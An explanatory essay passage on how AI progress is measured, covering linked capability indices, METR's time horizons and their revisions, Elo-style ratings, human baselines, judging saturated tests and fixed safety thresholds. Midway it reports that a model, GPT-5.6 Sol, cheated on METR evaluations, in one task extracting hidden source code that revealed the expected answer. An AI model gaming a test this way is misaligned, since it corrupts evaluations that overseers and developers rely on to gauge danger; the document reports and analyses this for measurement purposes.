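Those who think distances on a linked scale are meaningful can point to the 2024 speed-up, which appears in both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible trends to each of four measures of progress and checked how well they predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

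Lewis objects that the measures may share a source of error. METR's collection of tasks also combines a set of short software tasks with a set of longer ones. Scores on it began to rise faster once models could do about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the short set ends. Longer tasks can separate models more sharply because every step has to succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from about 35% to 60%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like an acceleration when the tasks became longer.

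According to Lewis, the measure that showed no speed-up was WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't need to be linked to others. That fits the objection, but WeirdML is also a shallow test, so a real change of pace would be harder to see on it.

The objection means that the index and the time horizon don't independently confirm the speed-up. It doesn't rule out a real speed-up, since reasoning models did solve problems that earlier models could not. But its size is more doubtful, because a figure such as "twice as fast" depends on the curve, the choice of tests and how they were joined.

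If one gap on a scale is much larger than another, it may also represent a larger gain even when the scale's steps are unequal. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about four points apart, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, although similar lengths of time separated the two pairs of releases. GPT-4's 90% range starts at about 121, so the first gap could be as large as nine points, which is still less than half the second. Only a severe distortion of the scale would make the two equal. Lewis allows for rough comparisons of this kind, noting that even without a unit of democracy, people can tell that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is.

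Many practical questions can be answered without knowing the distances between scores. Suppose the best open-weight model in November reaches the leading model's score from May. It is six months behind, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change this, because the calculation uses only the order of the models and their dates. A company choosing a model, or a government checking whether a system has passed the level of an earlier one, also needs only the order.

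A linked series can therefore support statements like these, provided that the uncertainty ranges are narrow enough:

- Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-4 on the kinds of tasks in the tests.
- The best AI systems improved over the past year, even though the published score on a rebased index fell.
- One developer's best model is about six months behind another's.
- A model that hasn't taken a certain test should score about 60% on it. Anyone can check this by running the test.
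- The gain between one pair of models was larger than the gain between another pair, if the difference is several-fold and remains when researchers change the curve and the tests.

It can't, on its own, support these:

- GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- The gain from 160 to 170 was as large as the gain from 130 to 140.
- AI is improving at a constant rate because the line is straight.
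- AI progress became exactly 1.9 times as fast in 2024.
- AI is halfway to human ability, or will be able to do a particular job when the index reaches 200.
- The whole rise since 2021 is improvement in a single skill.

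## Yardsticks meant to outlast a single test

A percentage score stops being useful once its benchmark is saturated, and a point on a linked scale means little unless the reader knows which tests went into it. Some trackers have therefore looked for a measure that would still be meaningful when the tests change. METR, whose time horizon served earlier as a check on linked scales, measures AI systems by how long people take to do the same work. Artificial Analysis and others rate systems against people or against one another. Researchers have also tried to get more information out of saturated tests.

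### Difficulty measured in human hours

METR introduced its unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Individual benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, and without a common measure nobody could meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method, which has four steps:

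1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of two and eight hours is four.) Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times, with software that gives it tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and rescore them.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the system's chance of success for each task length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of length counts as an equal step.
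4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon.

Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while task length doubles four times. Each doubling therefore halves the odds, so they are even at four hours. The system has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour.

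AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for four hours. Its chance of success on a particular four-hour task may also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes by one METR estimate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

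The next table shows the scale's range. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from the journalist Timothy Lee. The last figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and is based on the enlarged set of tasks that METR introduced in November 2026.

| System | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
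| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

No single percentage could cover this range. On a test of eight-hour tasks, the first four systems would all score close to zero.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task set, which increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and re-estimated 14 models. The unit was still hours, so the chart did not drop as the Artificial Analysis index does when its tests change. But the slope since 2023 became steeper. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon over that period fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. The doubling time for the whole record since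 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

The new estimate falls just inside the old one's range of 129 to 211 days, so the two are compatible. Still, anyone who quoted the recent trend in December 2025 and again in February 2026 would have reported a large acceleration that came mostly from the choice of tasks. Estimates for individual models also changed. Lee's figure for GPT-5, from after the revision, is about three hours, compared with the two hours and 17 minutes above.

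METR revised its results again in March, this time without changing the tasks. It corrected a mistake in regularisation, a mathematical penalty that keeps the fitted curves from becoming extreme. According to METR (2026), the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, because the task set was nearing saturation and the results had become more sensitive to how METR analysed them.

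### Beyond the longest tasks

Saturation squeezes scores together near the ceiling of an ordinary benchmark, but it spreads the estimates apart on METR's scale. When a system solves most of the longest tasks, the results don't show where its success rate would drop to 50%, so METR has to extend the curve beyond the tasks it tested.

In an invented example, a system succeeds on eight of every nine one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the test are 20 that take people 16 hours each. If the system solves 12 of those 20, a curve through the two success rates crosses 50% at about 31 hours. If it solves 15, the curve crosses 50% at about 357 hours, or nine working weeks. Three more successes raise the estimate more than elevenfold. METR's real estimates vary less because it uses tasks of many lengths and penalizes extreme curves.

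The estimates still vary widely. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14 and a half hours, to about eight or 20. The published estimate of 12 hours is lower, probably because of the March correction. Version 1.1 had little headroom almost from the start. When METR released it, it conceded that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated.

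In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The chart could still show that the newest systems were above 16 hours but no longer how far above, which is what someone following the pace of progress would want to know.

Cheating made the top of the scale even harder to read. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating runs. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's summary before publication. A successful run that breaks the rules could show a dangerous skill, a flaw in the test, or both,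 and the time horizon doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its task set again in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

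This was faster than informed people had expected. In April, Lee extended the trend and projected week-long tasks in 2027. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, Cotra, who has since joined METR, had called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The newest horizon would be near the top of the January range, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

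The update also makes hours a weaker unit, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates, according to Faisal. Lee reckons that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour, and that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Hours were appealing because they came from outside the test, from people METR had timed. If experts guess how long the longest tasks take, the top of the scale depends on their judgment.

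ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much such uncertainty matters by allowing for failed human attempts, averages based on few people, and tasks that nobody finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

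The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A system could move through the two-to-30-minute range quickly, and the chart would show a burst of progress that was due in large part to the scale.

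Because hours are a familiar unit, readers can easily apply METR's time horizons to work they don't describe. METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a result that a program can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google, so the chart would imply roughly nine hours and six. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam's comparison mixes two companies'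 methods with an extrapolation that METR did not make. But OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

METR designed its new open-ended tasks to help close this gap, but it can't express the results in hours. In one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. The newest models still reached a level METR describes as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show improvement, but nobody can convert a step between them into a doubling time, and there are too few such tasks to establish a trend.

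### Ratings with no top score

Pairwise ratings need neither a clock nor a maximum score. Arpad Elo devised the best-known version for chess. A player's rating depends on results against other rated players. If A has rating *R*ᴬ and B has rating *R*ᴮ, the share of contests that A should win is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as before, with an opponent in place of a test. Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or ten wins for each loss.

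Such ratings have no ceiling because a better opponent can always appear, whereas the share of wins against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%. If each new model wins 64% of its comparisons with the previous one, each is rated 100 points higher than the last, and this can go on indefinitely.

An Elo scale needs an anchor because its formula uses only the differences between ratings. An anchor can quickly become outdated. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis fixed human experts at 1000 on GDPval-AA, an office-document test that it scores with Elo ratings, so a model rated 1400 was expected to produce better work than an expert ten times out of eleven. By October the company had re-anchored the scale to an AI system at 1600.

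One good reason to change anchors is that comparisons with an opponent with a very different rating give little information. A model rated 600 points above the experts should win about 97 of 100 comparisons with them. If the experts happen to win two instead of three, the model's estimated lead is 676 points, and if they win four, it is 552. A few careless judgments could therefore shift the whole scale. Comparisons with another strong AI system are closer to even, so they locate the model more precisely.

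Re-anchoring also brings back the reset that Elo ratings seemed to avoid. If the system chosen as the anchor was rated 1750 on the old scale, fixing it at 1600 lowers every rating by 150 points. The gaps between models stay the same, but someone comparing a June article with an October one would think every model had gotten worse. Readers also lose the comparison with experts, which was the most useful part of the old scale, unless the publisher keeps including the experts' documents in the ratings and reports their new scores.

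Ratings with no maximum can still saturate if the tasks become too easy. Suppose two models both produce flawless documents on half of the tasks, and the better model wins 90% of the time on the other half. Judges can only guess between two flawless documents, so the better model wins 70% overall. Its lead would be about 382 points on the harder half alone, but it is only 147 over the whole set. As more tasks become easy, the leaders' ratings bunch together. Someone watching the ratings would see progress slow and might not realise that the test was nearly saturated.

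### People as the measure

Stanford HAI's AI Index uses a simpler human yardstick, plotting AI scores as a percentage of the human score. The percentage is easy to read and makes different tests look comparable.

Dividing by the human score moves the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If people score 90% on a test, the best possible AI result is 111% of the human baseline. If they score 50%, it is 200%. Two lines on a chart could flatten at these heights in the same year, and a reader might conclude that AI was much further ahead of people in the second subject, when the only difference was how well people had done. The result also depends on which people set the baseline. On a test where average adults score 40% and specialists score 80%, an AI score of 60% is 150% of the average adult baseline but 75% of the specialist baseline.

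Epoch AI has tried judging models by the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. An employer would learn more from this than from an index value of 174. But it is one employer's view of one kind of work, and a pass-or-fail standard can't show how much models improve before or after they meet it.

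### More information from a full test

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* instead keeps the old questions and uses a language model to judge and compare written records of correct solutions. This approach would let trackers postpone a reset.

The researchers recreated saturation with past models. They grouped the models by half-year of release and used each group as references for the next. They converted the judge's comparisons into an ability estimate based on its comparisons of reference models of known ability.

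The 5.3-fold improvement over the baseline is a fall in average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. Squaring exaggerates the improvement. The typical error fell by a little more than half, from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The result also depended on the judges comparing records. When they scored each record separately, the average squared error was 1.01, which was not reliably better than the baseline. Simple features such as answer length did somewhat better, at 0.86, but that improvement over the baseline was not statistically significant either.

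The method worked best in programming, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in hacking, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. It also remained accurate when the new models were far more capable than the reference models, which matters because the method is meant to extend a test past its ceiling.

But the method depends on seeing how the model worked. Hiding the model's reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in programming, hacking and science. In hacking, hiding its use of software tools raised the error about fourfold. Developers of the leading closed models usually withhold the full reasoning. With reasoning hidden for every model, the judges still beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only in programming.

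In early 2025 the judges badly underestimated the first reasoning models in mathematics. Their estimates were two to three units too low, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models of the same period. The researchers suspected that the judges might be unused to long reasoning, but removing that reasoning from the records only halved the error. The new models seem to have differed in some deeper way in how their work related to their ability.

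The researchers could detect this because they had harder questions to check against, which someone tracking progress with only a saturated test would not have. Using the method for several years would compound the problem, since each half-year's estimates would become the references for the next. Occasional results from a new, harder test would catch such errors, so the method can make resets less frequent but can't replace them.

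### Thresholds fixed in advance

A developer or government may also say beforehand that a model needs stronger safeguards once it passes a certain score on a test. Saturation can make such a rule fail in several ways.

Suppose a rule takes effect when a system scores 80% on a hacking test with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2, as in the stylised example. That score corresponds to an ability of about 137. When the test saturates, an agency replaces it with one of difficulty 160 and keeps the 80% threshold, so the rule now takes effect at an ability of about 167. This relaxes the rule by 30 points, or two years of progress at 15 points a year, although its wording is the same and 80% on a harder test may even sound stricter.

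Keeping the old test creates a different problem, because every new model passes 80% and the rule no longer separates a model slightly over the line from one far beyond it. The agency could add a second threshold at 99%, but on a test of 100 tasks the step from 98% to 99% is a single task, equivalent to 3.5 points of ability or nearly three months of progress. One faulty task could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A threshold above the noise ceiling would be worse. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified put the limit for honest work at about 84%, so a rule set at 90% on that test might never have taken effect.

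These problems became practical in the summer of 2026, when US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models. Three weeks before the deadline, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had overtaken the older hacking benchmarks. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which uses AI to probe clients' defences, said its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that his team had written the tests off as useless by late 2025. Armadin benefits if public tests seem inadequate, but later results fit Slater's account. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

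An agency that relied on such tests in August would have found several leading models scoring near the maximum and learned little about which was more dangerous. The agencies may have written harder tests of their own, which outsiders can't inspect because the process is classified. Secrecy would keep the questions out of developers' training data. But private tests also saturate, and nobody outside government would know when these had.

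Stating the threshold in hours does not solve the problem. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a range of 5 to 66 hours, so an evaluator could not have said with confidence whether it had passed a threshold of one working day or one working week. A rule that refers to an earlier system, such as "at least as capable at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview", would hold up better because evaluators would only need to rank the two models. They could run both on whatever test is current, as long as the developer keeps the older model available.

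Whatever unit it uses, a rule must also cover cases where the test can't give an answer. If safeguards are required only after a clear result above the threshold, saturation delays them, because wide uncertainty ranges make clear results rare. Saturation brings safeguards forward if the developer must instead show that the model is below the threshold. The second rule would require safeguards for some models that turn out to be harmless, but it would give developers a reason to fund harder tests before the old ones saturate.
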